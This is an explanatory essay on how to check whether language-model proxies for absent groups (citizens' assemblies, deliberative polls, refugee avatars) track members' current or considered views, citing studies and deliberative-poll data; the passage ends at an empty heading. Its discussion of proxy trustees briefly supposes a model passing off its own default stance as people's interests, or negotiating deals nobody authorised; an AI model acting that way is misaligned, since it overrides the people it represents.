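# Checking whether AI proxies of absent groups track their members' considered views

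## What AI proxies for absent groups are

An AI proxy is a language model set up to speak, rank options or vote for a person or group that is not present. The people it represents, its absent constituents, are affected by a decision but cannot or do not take part in the discussion that leads to it. Citizens' assemblies, public consultations and company panels all have absent constituents, since the people who attend are rarely a fair sample of those the decision affects. Researchers began seriously trying language models on this problem after GPT-4 was released in early 2023. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, sorted the projects of the following year or so by what the model did. Depending on the project, it summarised submissions, merged many opinions into a few statements, ran the discussion or represented people. In practice, representing people meant predicting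 their judgments on policies they had not yet seen.

In a 2026 trial at Delft University of Technology, reported in *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues put sixteen master's students from one course, a narrow sample for either question, into online groups of four to discuss two disputed Dutch climate policies. One would make homeowners improve the energy performance of their houses, and the other would build more wind farms in the North Sea. The chat paused for half a minute after every two and a half minutes of discussion. During each pause, the model DeepSeek-V4 compared the conversation with profiles of Dutch residents, which the researchers had derived from a national survey of more than 12,000 people, and picked the profile most likely to be missing from the group. It then posted a card with that resident's background and probable points of disagreement, and argued for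 the resident's position with evidence from a library of documents.

In a comparison session the model only summarised and looked for common ground. The students rated the missing-resident version higher for balancing the arguments (an average of 5.17 against 3.98), and with it fewer of them moved further in the direction their group already leaned. The study had only four groups, too few to settle much, and Xia and colleagues call the findings descriptive. Every measurement also came from the students, who could report that an argument was new to them. Even a larger trial of the same design would therefore not show whether the homeowners in the survey would have made that argument, or stood by it after hearing the reply.

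### Building a proxy

The simplest proxy is a language model given a persona prompt, which describes a person and instructs the model to answer as that person. The prompt in *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) contains a question with a scale from 0 to 10, thirteen personal details (including party, age, race, gender, education, household income, state and housing) and a request to reply with only a number. Asking the same question with hundreds of such descriptions produces a synthetic survey, a practice researchers call silicon sampling.

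The method works, to the extent it does, because a language model learns from a large amount of text which words tend to follow which. A description in the prompt makes some answers more likely than others. The answer is therefore a guess based on what the training text associates with people who fit the description, and much of that text may have been written by people who do not.

Sometimes the model also chooses whom to portray. *The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) describes a tool that gave a student assembly on campus sustainability an AI "empty chair". GPT-4o read the transcript and invented three missing stakeholders, each with a job, an income, a political leaning and a life story. The prompts required at least one person with little interest in the subject and instructed the model not to be too polite. An auditor of such a system has to examine whom the model chose to portray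 as well as the words it gave them.

Besides a description, a proxy can draw on survey records or interviews. Xia and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to group survey respondents with similar backgrounds, attitudes and arguments, and a model then wrote one profile for each group. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested agents that interview a person about the policy at issue and then argue for that person in a discussion among agents. The public platform *Habermolt* (2026) also starts with an interview, then runs the deliberation while the user is away. A model can also be fine-tuned, which means training it further on examples of the answers it should give. Lazar and Manuali describe a project that trained models on survey data from the 2022 Brazilian election, with the aim of having them stand in for individual voters.

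Adding detail to a persona does not always make it more accurate. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers removed demographic and personality details from the personas but kept each person's initial belief and familiarity with the topic. Removing the details had no consistent effect on how well the models matched the person's later opinion. This suggests that age, income and the other removed details add little once the persona includes the person's initial opinion. The experiment cannot show how much the initial beliefs contributed, because they were never removed.

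### Who is absent

The reason a group is absent determines what an auditor can check. Checking is easy when the missing people could answer a survey but did not attend. These people included the university's staff and faculty for the student assembly, and most of the Dutch public for the Delft groups. With enough money and time, an auditor can survey a few hundred of them on the assembly's question and compare their answers with the proxy's. The auditor can also invite some of them to a separate discussion and see what views they hold at the end.

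Other groups are hard to reach. Albrecht (2025), in *Does the United Nations need agents?*, built "Ask Amina", a talking avatar of a refugee in the Metche camp in Chad, which houses mostly Masalit people who fled Darfur. An AI agent gathers surveys, reports, local news and folklore into a library, and the system looks up relevant passages before it answers (retrieval-augmented generation). Albrecht tested Amina on twenty questions from four surveys that were not in the library, and it answered sixteen correctly. If we treat these questions as a random draw from all those an aid worker might ask, a score of 80 per cent is consistent with a true accuracy of anywhere from roughly 58 to 92 per cent.

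Albrecht (2025) argues in *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action* that where war or disease rules out a survey, such personas' answers may be better than no data. But the test was possible only because somebody had managed to survey the refugees. Where no survey is possible, the personas cannot be tested, and the auditor has to assume that accuracy carries over from a camp where interviewers could work to one where they could not. Albrecht also reports that practitioners at a workshop on the project objected that refugees "are very capable of speaking for themselves". Some groups are considered hard to reach only because nobody has funded a trip to interview them.

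Nobody can ask infants or people not yet born for their views. Parents can answer for a small child, but then the parents are the proxy. Scheuermann and Aristidou (2024), in *Could AI Speak on Behalf of Future Humans?*, count future generations, along with nature, among the "voiceless" whom a model might speak for. *Introducing the Unheard* describes experiments without models in Japan, Bangladesh and Nepal, in which living people played an "imaginary future generation". The idea goes back to the Haudenosaunee practice of considering a decision from seven generations ahead. No member of a future generation exists whose answer could prove a role-player or a model wrong. An auditor can check whether the facts in the proxy's argument are sound and whether its position stays the same when the question is reworded, but neither check is evidence of what future people will think. Such a proxy is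 an advocate for interests that its makers have assumed, and they should label it as one.

### Raising arguments and standing in

How much proof a proxy needs also depends on what people let it do. Scheuermann and Aristidou distinguish a right to voice, which lets the proxy offer arguments and analysis while people make the decision, from a right to decide, which lets it cast a vote.

A proxy doesn't have to match its group's views as closely when it is used only to raise arguments. If a proxy for shopkeepers objects that a street closure will cost them deliveries, those present can ask whether that is true and whether it matters, and a good objection is still good even if few shopkeepers would have thought of it. The arguments do have to be relevant, factually correct and new to the discussion. The main risk is in how they are presented. If an argument comes on a card with a name and a life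 story, listeners may mistake it for testimony that shopkeepers object to the closure, a claim that needs evidence from shopkeepers themselves.

A proxy stands in for a group when it states a position as the group's own, ranks options for it or votes. Its output can count without anyone reviewing it, so an error can pass straight into the result. For this role, an auditor has to know how many members hold each position and also how much influence the proxy has, because a proxy with the right position can still give its constituents too much or too little weight. Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 simulated deliberations in which agents divided a budget among four AI safety priorities. They measured a persona's influence as 100 minus half the sum of the absolute differences between the budget it wanted and the budget the group adopted. If a persona wants 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent and the group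 settles on 25 each, the differences add up to 40 and the score is 80. Agents pulled the budget closer to their persona's wishes when instructed to write at length or to cooperate less. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than agents on any of the other four models, and agents on Mistral Large had less. Two absent groups with equally accurate proxies could therefore have unequal influence.

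Lazar and Manuali would keep language models out of formal democratic decisions. They would object even to a perfectly accurate proxy, because they think parts of the process have value in themselves and that people with competing interests need a fair and transparent procedure to settle them. In a later experiment, 746 people tried the system of Anthis and colleagues. They mostly preferred to take part in person, though they liked having an agent better than giving their input to a single model. The AI Frontiers essay *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* is sympathetic to the idea, but it treats a proxy that votes for its owner as far more speculative than one that helps people decide on ballot measures.

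Published tests cover some of these uses better than others. In *Too Open for Opinion?*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 studies that simulate people with language models and found that only 11 included any free text. Tests with fixed options are relevant to proxies that rank or vote, but they are weak evidence on whether a proxy can voice a group's reasons, which is what the Delft tool and the empty chair do.

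### A view that does not exist yet

Even when absent members can be reached, the central difficulty in checking their proxy is that they usually have no considered view to compare with its answer. A considered view is the one they would hold after balanced information and discussion under stated conditions, whereas their current opinion is the answer they would give today without further information. An assembly exists so that people can learn and argue before they decide, so absent members arguably ought to contribute their considered view. Unlike an election forecast, which can be checked against the result, a forecast of a considered view can be checked only if somebody organises the deliberation. One way to do this is a deliberative poll, which surveys a random sample of people before and after they study and discuss an issue.

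*From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) points out that researchers typically score AI representatives against preferences that people have already expressed. That standard suits a delegate, who repeats constituents' wishes, better than a trustee, who judges what serves them best. Interviewing people beforehand also doesn't capture how a discussion would change their views. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people changed their policy views more when they joined the discussion themselves than when an agent spoke for them. An agent that sticks to what a person said in an interview may therefore defend a position that the person would have abandoned by the end of the meeting.

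An auditor needs to measure two things, which Wali and Tayyab call static fidelity and dynamic fidelity. Static fidelity is how well a proxy reproduces a group's opinions at one moment. Dynamic fidelity is how well it reproduces the way those opinions change after information or discussion. To measure dynamic fidelity, an auditor subtracts the group's average answer before a briefing from its average afterwards, does the same for the proxy, and compares the two differences. Researchers have mainly assessed static fidelity, as *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) notes.

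An invented example shows how the two can differ. A town wants to close its high street to cars, and its assembly includes no night-shift workers. An auditor surveys 100 night-shift workers, gives them a balanced briefing that includes a plan for a night bus, lets them discuss it for a day and surveys them again. Two proxies answer the same question before and after the same briefing.

| | In favour before | In favour after | Change |
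|---|---|---|---|
| Night-shift workers | 30% | 55% | +25 points |
| Proxy A | 31% | 24% | −7 points |
| Proxy B | 50% | 75% | +25 points |

Proxy A passes the static test almost perfectly, so an auditor who ran only that test would approve it. It then votes against a plan that most of the workers have come to support. The no-change baseline, which assumes that deliberation leaves opinions unchanged, predicts 30 per cent support and comes closer to the truth than Proxy A. Proxy B predicts the right amount of change but starts from too high an estimate of support, so it correctly predicts a majority but overstates it by 20 points.

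Wali and Tayyab gave GPT-5.1 personas the briefing materials from America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of 526 American voters. On questions about the opposing party, the voters had become slightly less hostile (a shift of −0.21 on the 0–10 scale), while the personas became more hostile (+0.50). Wali and Tayyab conclude that the model reproduces the voters' initial opinions but reverses the change. Yet they did not directly evaluate the initial opinions, and on one hostile statement the personas started 3.2 points below the voters, so GPT-5.1 may well have gotten both the initial opinions and the change wrong. The voters had also talked with one another and heard competing experts, whereas the personas only had the briefing materials.

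### The order of the checks

An auditor first decides whether the proxy should predict members' current opinions or their considered views, and whether it will raise arguments or stand in for absent members. The next step is to choose the human reference, the data from members that the proxy will be compared with. The auditor tests current opinion first, using an ordinary survey, because if the proxy gets this wrong, any later change in its answers is hard to interpret. The auditor then checks how the proxy represents minorities within the group, since a good average can hide errors about them.

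After that, it makes sense to test how the proxy's answers change, starting with its response to a briefing and comparing the result with the no-change baseline. A proxy that will take part in discussion needs a separate test of its behavior in that setting. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) describes a pilot in which deliberation did not bring the preferences of persona-prompted models closer together, although it had done so for members of the human assemblies used for comparison.

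A proxy can also agree with its constituents by accident, because their view matches the model's default stance, the position it gives when told to speak for nobody. The auditor therefore compares the proxy's answers with that default stance, then asks members to judge and correct what the proxy has said in their name. Finally, the auditor uses answers from a calibration sample, a small set of real members, to test and correct the proxy and to decide whether the remaining error is tolerable for the intended use. For a hard-to-reach group, the auditor often lacks the data to complete these comparisons, and for future people, only the comparison with the default stance is possible. The proxy can then still supply arguments for others to weigh, but its accuracy can't be used to justify giving it a vote.

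## Choosing what the proxy should predict

Whoever commissions an AI proxy can ask it for members' current opinion, their considered view, or a judgment about their best interests, meaning what would make their lives go better whether or not they agree. Suppose a city is considering a plan to make landlords insulate old rented flats. Among private tenants, 36 per cent support the plan today, 54 per cent would support it after a day of study and discussion, and nearly all would save money under it. If a proxy reports "about a third in favour", that is accurate for current opinion but about 20 points too low for the considered view, and it doesn't address the tenants' interests. An auditor can't determine by testing which of these matters, so someone has to choose before the testing starts.

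### Wishes, judgment and interests

The choice between following people's wishes and serving their interests is an old one. In his 1774 *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, Edmund Burke answered a colleague who had told voters that a member of Parliament's will should be subservient to theirs. Burke agreed that the voters' will should prevail if government were only a matter of will, but he thought lawmaking was a matter of reason and judgment. Under binding instructions, he argued, "the determination precedes the discussion", and the people who decide are perhaps three hundred miles from the arguments. He promised to give his constituents' wishes great weight but kept the final judgment for himself, which made him the standard example of a trustee.

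Burke's complaint applies to a proxy that repeats a survey, since the tenants answered before the assembly heard any evidence. But current opinion is the only target that members have expressed themselves. An auditor can check it with an ordinary survey, and the proxy's makers have little room to substitute their own preferences for the tenants'. On matters that tenants know at first hand, such as how cold their flats get, a briefing may add nothing. The case for predicting current opinion is weaker when the plan is unfamiliar. A tenant may oppose the plan because she wrongly believes that her landlord could evict her during the works, and a faithful delegate would repeat that mistake in the assembly.

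A proxy for best interests could set the mistake aside, but then the auditor would have nothing to check it against. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin, whose 1967 book is still the usual starting point on political representation, thought both sides of the dispute were partly right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, she wanted representatives to act in people's interest, but in ways those people would not object to. An earlier version of the entry points out that Pitkin never adequately explained how to identify those interests. She instead judged representatives by the reasons they give for going against people's wishes. This works better for a politician than for a language model, which can write a fluent justification for almost any position. A model told to work out what is good for people may also present its own default stance as their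 interest, a risk relevant to the trustee prompts in *From Delegates to Trustees*.

Burke at least answered to voters. He acted on his principle, on Irish trade among other matters, and by 1780 he had caused so much discontent in Bristol that he could not win there. He withdrew from the poll and accepted a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham. Members can dismiss a proxy only if its operators give them that power.

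The considered view lies between the delegate's target and the trustee's. It accepts Burke's point that opinions formed before a discussion shouldn't settle the matter, but it relies on the members' judgment rather than the representative's. Andrew Rehfeld, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that the delegate-trustee contrast conflates whose good a representative aims at, whose judgment the representative relies on, and how much the threat of sanctions matters. A considered-view proxy aims at whatever good its members aim at, and tenants who have studied an insulation plan for a day may still vote purely as tenants. Burke would have disliked this, because he thought the member for Bristol should resist Bristol's interest when it conflicted with the nation's.

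The main argument for predicting considered views is that most people want their opinions to rest on facts. If the tenant who feared eviction learned that the plan forbids it, she would presumably want her new opinion counted instead of her old one. One could even define a person's interests as whatever that person would want with full information and unlimited time to think. A day with a good briefing is a limited but practical version of those conditions. However, whoever writes the briefing can influence the answer, and a council that dislikes tenants' current views has an obvious motive to claim that they would change their minds.

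Politicians already make forecasts of this kind. Jane Mansbridge uses the term "anticipatory representation" for politicians acting on what they think voters will reward at the next election rather than on what they promised at the last one. But advertising may shape voters' opinions on election day as much as study does, so a politician who predicts those opinions well is not necessarily predicting a considered view.

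### Objections to forecasting a view nobody has reached

The first difficulty is authorisation. Tenants who said in a survey that they oppose the plan did not agree to be represented by a model's prediction that they would have changed their minds. Wendy Salkin's account of informal representatives helps explain how a proxy can gain influence without their agreement. On this account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, an audience makes someone a group's representative by treating that person's statements as the group's own or by relying on them to learn what the group wants. Salkin distinguishes this from authorisation. An assembly member who asks the tenants' proxy what the tenants want has given it a representative's influence, possibly without the tenants' knowledge.

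Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, raised a deeper objection to assemblies of real people. She opposes letting mini-publics make decisions. These are small groups of randomly selected citizens who deliberate on an issue. Defenders say a mini-public both mirrors the population and improves on its raw opinion. If so, its conclusion is likely to be what other citizens would have concluded had they taken part.

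Lafont argues that a mini-public's resemblance to the population and the quality of its conclusions are separate reasons for obeying it, and that neither supports the other. If the reason is quality, there is no particular need for the mini-public to resemble the population, since experts or a panel screened for bias might do better. It also becomes hard to explain why ordinary people who haven't deliberated should vote in elections. If the reason is resemblance, that gives no grounds for preferring the opinions members form through deliberation to the ones people already hold. In her view, deliberation is meant above all to convince the people a decision will bind. Citizens who have to accept a conclusion without having followed the reasons are deferring blindly, which she later criticised as a democratic "shortcut". Relying on a proxy's forecast is a further shortcut, because the members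 of a mini-public have at least deliberated.

Lazar and Manuali object that AI representatives treat people's preferences as static, because they extrapolate from an initial survey and give nobody a chance to update. They think a design with several rounds could fix this. But it could not give people the experience of arguing with those who disagree, seeing the matter from their side and moving towards them. Lazar and Manuali value that experience for its own sake, and it also helps people with opposed interests find terms they can live with. A forecast of the tenants' eventual views gives the tenants none of that experience, and it lets the landlords avoid facing them. Lazar and Manuali concede that AI agents could track people's preferences more faithfully than politicians do, and they think the experiment is worth running.

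*Talk to a Human . . . Speak to a Human* (Pressly, 2026), a workshop draft, raises an objection that better technology would not remove. Pressly imagines "Citibot", a publicly owned AI tool that deliberates at least as well as people do, and argues that it would still fall short as a partner in democratic deliberation because users can shut it down but it has no such power over them, it isn't subject to the laws under discussion in the way citizens are, and nobody can punish it. Pressly also worries that people who get used to a patient, well-informed machine will become less tolerant of their actual neighbours.

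This argument concerns talk between citizens more than talk between representatives, and it applies only partly to a proxy, which pays no rent itself but speaks for tenants who do. A problem arises when the proxy negotiates. If it accepts a higher rent increase in exchange for faster building work, nobody on the tenants' side has agreed to the deal, and the landlords would be unwise to rely on it.

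Most of these objections apply far more strongly to a proxy that makes decisions than to one that informs human decisions. Advocates of simulated deliberation generally want simulations to help people deliberate and want people to make the decisions. They reject replacing people entirely as firmly as Lafont does. Some would let a simulated participant join a human group when the organisers cannot recruit anyone with a missing perspective. They say the stakes should be low, the simulation must not become an excuse for failing to invite marginalised people, and the facilitator should ask those present to respond to what the simulated participant says. They also say the organisers should disclose the model, the prompts and how many times they ran the simulation.

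What would happen without the proxy also matters. If the tenants were never going to attend, a forecast doesn't deprive them of a conversation, and without it the assembly would hear nothing about them. But this argument depends on their having been unable to come. An organiser who has a cheap proxy may decide not to pay for the childcare or evening session that could have let them attend.

The objections therefore don't rule out forecasting, but they do rule out treating a forecast as consent. The claim "A majority of tenants would probably support this after a day of study" can be true whether or not anyone authorised it, but "The tenants support this" is false if most of them currently don't. If members can be reached, an organiser can ask them beforehand whether, and under what conditions, they want a proxy to depart from their stated opinion. That would answer much of the worry about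 authorisation, though not Lafont's worry about blind deference.

### Writing the target down

The conclusions tenants would reach if they thought about an issue depend on what they read, who else is in the room, how long they have and when somebody asks them.

Tenants could reach a different conclusion if their briefing gives only the average saving on heating bills than if it also shows how much rents rose under the last such scheme. Ten tenants will hear different arguments if they talk only among themselves than if small landlords join them, and the mix of people can affect the results. An hour may be long enough to clear up a misunderstanding about eviction but too short to work through ten years of costs.

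It is easy to forget to specify when the views will be measured. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* reports on a deliberative poll, *America in One Room*, that surveyed both the deliberators and a control group after the weekend of discussion and again about a year later. By then, the deliberators still differed significantly from the control group in how they intended to vote and how they actually voted, which the article attributes to greater political engagement. A proxy could predict people's answers correctly for the last day of deliberation but not for the following year. An auditor checking the later date also needs a control group to separate the effect of deliberation from the effect of a year of news, which changes everybody's opinions.

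For the tenants, a target that somebody could test might read as follows (the city and the plan are invented):

> The proxy predicts what percentage of adults renting privately in Northgate, in buildings from before 1980, would tick "support" or "strongly support" for a proposed rule if they attended a one-day meeting about it in May 2027. The rule would require landlords to insulate these buildings by 2032 and let them add up to 30 euros a month to the rent for ten years. At the meeting, the tenants would read the assembly's twelve-page briefing, discuss it in moderated groups of ten, and question two experts chosen by the tenants' union and two chosen by the landlords' association. They would then answer privately that afternoon.

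The sentence is awkward, but each part of it rules out an excuse for a failed prediction. Without the rent figure, the proxy's makers could say that the tenants had a different plan in mind, and if the sentence didn't specify when the questionnaire was given, they could say that the tenants needed more time to absorb the arguments.

To test the prediction, an auditor could hold the meeting with a random sample of 200 tenants. The sampling error would be about 7 percentage points either way, and somewhat more because people in the same discussion group influence one another. If the proxy predicts 54 per cent and the meeting produces 49, the difference could be due to chance, but if the meeting produces 35, the proxy has failed.

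Even a target this precise leaves a gap, because some invited tenants will refuse to come, and they may be the very people the assembly was missing. The auditor can compare the refusers' initial opinions with those of the people who came, but can only assume how the refusers would have changed their minds.

### Individuals, distributions and outcomes

The target sentence is about a percentage, and a proxy can get the percentage right while being wrong about nearly everyone. Suppose that, of 100 tenants, 54 support the plan after deliberating and 46 oppose it, and that a set of 100 individual proxies produces the same split. In the worst case, the proxies show all 46 opponents as supporters and 46 of the supporters as opponents, so they are wrong about 92 of the 100 people. These errors don't matter in a report on what tenants think as a group, but they are a serious failure in an agent that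 speaks for a named tenant.

An auditor can also compare only the collective outcome, but whether the proxies match then depends on the decision rule. If the proxies had produced 80 supporters, the distribution would be off by 26 points, but the outcome would still match under majority rule. Under a rule that requires two-thirds support, the proxies would pass a plan that the tenants would reject.

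Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, built a formal account of representation around that dependence. They begin with the most obvious standard, which is that a proxy should be a clone. In any situation *x*, it should make each possible statement *u* with the same probability as the person it represents:

π̃(u | x) = π\*(u | x)

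Here π\* describes the real person's behavior and π̃ the proxy's. They argue that this is both too strong and too weak as a test of a representative.

Requiring the proxy to be a clone that says exactly what a member would say is too strong, because much of what people say makes no difference to the decision. If a tenant would write "thirty euros is too much for me" and the proxy writes "I can't afford another thirty euros", the proxy has represented the tenant correctly even though it has failed as a clone. In principle, one could split every statement into relevant and irrelevant parts and compare only the relevant ones, but people can seldom draw that line in advance.

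The standard is too weak because collective decisions often take several rounds. A small error in a first comment changes the draft that everybody reads next, and the errors can compound. A perfect clone would avoid this problem, but in practice every proxy is an approximate copy. An auditor who scores a proxy's comments one at a time may miss how far the whole discussion has drifted.

Jarrett and colleagues therefore compare what happens at the end. They call any procedure that turns people's statements into a result a mechanism, written τ. It could be a vote, or a mediator who drafts a joint statement. Let ω be the result and Q(ω) a list of how good that result is for each participant. The auditor works out the average of Q when the real people take part, does the same with proxies in their place, and measures the gap:

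gap = max over τ and Q of L( E[Q(ω) | π\*, τ], E[Q(ω) | π̃, τ] )

E stands for the average over many runs, and L measures the distance between the two lists. "Max" means the auditor reports the largest gap across all the procedures and ways of valuing results under consideration. Proxies are equivalent to the people they represent when that gap is zero. Jarrett and colleagues prove that exact clones always meet this standard, and that proxies that are not clones can also meet it when part of what people say has no effect on anyone's expected payoff.

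Under this definition, proxies can be equivalent to the people they represent under one voting procedure but not another. Ana and Ben would vote for the insulation plan and Cleo against it, but Ben's proxy votes against it and Cleo's votes for it. Under a majority vote, the plan passes two to one either way, so the proxies are equivalent to the people. If the council instead insulates only the homes of those who vote yes, Ben misses out on insulation he wanted and Cleo gets insulation she didn't want, so the same proxies are no longer equivalent. An auditor who has tested a proxy under one procedure should test it again before anyone uses it under another.

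The definition also makes every proxy equivalent to every person if the procedure ignores what people say. More realistically, a procedure that overrides minorities will make a bad proxy for a minority look good.

### How fine-tuned representatives performed

Something like this happened in an experiment by Jarrett and colleagues. Their data came from 1,662 sessions in which 2,290 people in the United Kingdom discussed divisive political questions in groups of three to five. In each session, each person wrote an opinion, a language model acting as mediator drafted a consensus statement, each person wrote a critique of the draft, and the mediator revised it. They fine-tuned two versions of DeepMind's Chinchilla model, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, to write a person's critique from the question, the draft and that person's opinion. They tested the proxies on 330 sessions whose participants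 and questions the models had not seen in training.

One participant had written that too severe a wealth tax would make wealthy people take their money elsewhere. The larger fine-tuned proxy's response included the same concern, while the smaller one's contained only agreement with the draft and praise for its nuance.

To measure outcomes, the researchers replaced either one participant's critique or the whole group's with proxy-written ones, had the mediator write a new revision, and used another model to estimate how much the participants would agree with it. When the proxies were fine-tuned, estimated agreement fell little or not at all compared with the revision based on the human critiques. Proxies without fine-tuning did significantly worse.

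Jarrett and colleagues also had PaLM 2, a much larger model, compare the revised statements. When they replaced only one critique, all the proxies scored about the same, and even the small model without fine-tuning came within 13 per cent of the ceiling. They think this is probably because the mediator disregards outlying critiques. When they replaced every critique, the gap grew to 30 per cent, and the larger fine-tuned model did notably better than the others.

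Replacing a single member is the more relevant case for absent constituents, since a proxy usually joins people who did turn up. But in that case this comparison hardly distinguished good proxies from bad ones. An auditor who looks only at the group's final statement could approve a tenants' proxy that talks nonsense, because the mediator would have played down a real tenant's objection too. The auditor should therefore compare what the proxy said with what tenants say, and also check whether the procedure gives an unusual objection any weight.

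The experiment shows that fine-tuned proxies can work in a fairly easy version of the task. People had written the initial opinions themselves, so the proxies didn't have to infer what an absent person thinks. A model estimated the participants' agreement, and Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that human endorsement would be stronger evidence. They used one mediator and one model of agreement, so they did not search for the worst case that their own definition calls for. The participants saw the mediator's draft but not one another's comments, so the proxies were predicting a reaction to a text rather than a view formed in discussion. Both Chinchilla models are far behind those of late 2026, so the scores are weak evidence of what a current model would achieve. Jarrett and colleagues intended their proxies for trying out decision procedures and do not advocate using them to replace human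 accountability in decisions.

### Which target for which use

The right target depends mostly on what happens to the proxy's output.

| Use of the proxy | What it should predict | Where it has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting arguments to people who will decide | Reasons that members hold or would take seriously | The range of reasons, including minority ones |
| Telling a meeting where absent members stand | Current opinion | The distribution within the group |
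| Advising an assembly that has studied the issue | Considered view, under the assembly's own conditions | The distribution within the group |
| Acting as one person's agent | That person's current opinion, with changes only as the person allows | The individual |
| Ranking options or voting for a group | Considered view if members have agreed to this, otherwise current opinion | The distribution, and the outcome under the actual voting rule |
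| Speaking for people nobody can ask | Best interests, labelled as advocacy | No human reference exists |

A sensible default is for the proxy to predict what absent members would think under the assembly's own conditions. If the participants had two weekends and heard six experts, the proxy should predict what the absent tenants would think after the same process. Predicting what the tenants would think after a better briefing than the participants received may be useful for critiquing the assembly, but that is a different purpose.

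When the proxy only informs people, the organiser can report both views. The tenants' entry in the assembly's papers might read "36 per cent support the plan today, according to a survey of 400 tenants; we forecast 54 per cent after a one-day meeting, with a likely range of 45 to 63". The difference suggests that some opponents might change their minds after learning about the plan and discussing it. The council can also see that most tenants will be against the plan if it adopts it without explaining it. Showing both figures also makes it harder for a supporter of the plan to quote the forecast as if tenants had already said it.

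A proxy with a vote cannot avoid the choice in this way. Here only one of the two figures is a majority, so the proxy would vote one way on current opinion and the other way on the considered view. Before seeing either figure, the organisers should decide which one will determine the vote.

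## Finding out what people think after deliberating

Testing whether a proxy tracks considered views requires the views of members who have deliberated, since an ordinary survey records only current opinion. The best-documented way to get these views is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised.

### How a deliberative poll works

America in One Room, the poll whose briefing materials Wali and Tayyab gave to GPT-5.1, took place in Dallas over a long weekend in September 2019. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the design in enough detail to follow each step.

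NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited the 526 registered voters by random sampling from a standing panel that represents the whole country. An open invitation would have produced a different group. Lindell (2023) notes in *Internal dynamics at work*, a review of research on citizens' assemblies, that people who volunteer tend to be older and more engaged in the issue, while minorities, the young and the less advantaged take part less.

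Before seeing any material, everyone took a first survey, rating 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). They then received a briefing with the strongest evidence-based arguments for and against each proposal. A nonpartisan advisory committee and experts who disagreed with one another had checked the briefing.

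In Dallas, the organisers assigned people at random to groups of about 13, which stayed together all weekend. A trained moderator took each group through the arguments on both sides without revealing a personal opinion. Over 90 per cent of participants later disagreed strongly that their moderator had tried to influence the group. Each group agreed on questions to put to panels of competing experts. Before leaving on Sunday, all but three of the participants filled in the same questionnaire again, in private. The groups never voted or wrote a joint verdict, so nobody had to agree with the rest of their group.

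Meanwhile, a control group of 844 voters answered the same two surveys without the briefing or the discussions. Their answers show how much opinion would have moved anyway, because of that week's news or because people answer differently the second time. The estimated effect of the event is:

effect = (deliberators after − deliberators before) − (controls after − controls before)

For example, Democrats in Dallas gave the Republican Party an average of 19.5 on a "feeling thermometer" before the weekend and 32.6 after it, a rise of 13.1 points. The rating from Democrats in the control group fell by 0.7, so the estimated effect is 13.8 points.

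The subtraction is trustworthy only if the two groups were alike at the start. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* reports no significant difference between them on five of seven questions about general political knowledge, but they differed on the other two. An auditor would use the subtraction to judge a forecast of change, but the right comparison for a forecast of the final percentages is the second survey.

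### How opinions moved in Dallas

Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the 47 proposals as extremely polarised. On each, at least 15 per cent of Democrats and 15 per cent of Republicans had started at opposite ends of the scale, and most members of each party who took a side leaned towards their party's extreme. By Sunday the parties' averages had moved closer together on 22 of the 26. Fishkin and colleagues count 19 of these changes as statistically significant, including one where the gap barely narrowed but both parties ended up in favour. The count was 20 when they compared the deliberators with the control group.

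The table gives the average ratings for five of the proposals.

| Proposal | Democrats, before → after | Republicans, before → after | Gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.1 → 4.7 | 3.8 → 2.3 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership | 7.2 → 8.6 | 4.2 → 6.2 | 2.9 → 2.4 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 | 8.3 → 6.3 | 3.3 → 2.6 | 5.1 → 3.8 |
| Give every newborn a savings bond | 6.8 → 3.5 | 2.7 → 1.4 | 4.1 → 2.2 |
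| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 | 4.6 → 5.0 |

The parties usually moved closer without meeting in the middle. Both turned against the savings bond, which had been a centrepiece of a Democratic candidate's campaign, but Democrats' support fell further. Both became more supportive of the trade agreement. A proxy built on the assumption that deliberation makes everyone more moderate would have mispredicted Republicans' views on the minimum wage, which moved away from the midpoint. The narrowing was also far less common on the 21 proposals that had been less polarised, with a significant change on only five. An auditor therefore can't draw a general rule about deliberation from this event and use it as the reference for a new question.

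### Ten months later

Both groups answered the policy questions again in July 2020. The researchers averaged each person's answers on the 26 polarised proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). During the weekend, the deliberators had moved to the right on the economy and to the left on the other four subjects. By July they had moved much of the way back, and the remaining effect disappeared when the researchers compared them with the control group.

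Other effects lasted. The deliberators followed the election campaign more closely than the controls and were more likely to think their political opinions were worth listening to. They were also more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress, although they had shown no gain on this right after the weekend. In October 2020, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 3.8 percentage points among the controls and by 28.2 among the deliberators.

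Most of that last difference remains unexplained. The weekend's shift in policy views, the main route to a Biden vote that the researchers could identify before the election, raised the probability of such a vote by only about 2 percentage points. It would therefore be unwise to expect a similar difference after another deliberation.

*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* defends measuring considered views soon after the discussion, when the issues are fresh and people have just dealt with the competing arguments. Memories fade afterwards, and people go back to their usual friends and media. Measuring early is reasonable if the proxy will vote in an assembly that decides on its last day. It is less helpful to a council that wants to know whether tenants will still accept a rent increase next year. For the July 2020 policy scores, the no-change baseline would have been a good forecast.

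### Does the discussion matter?

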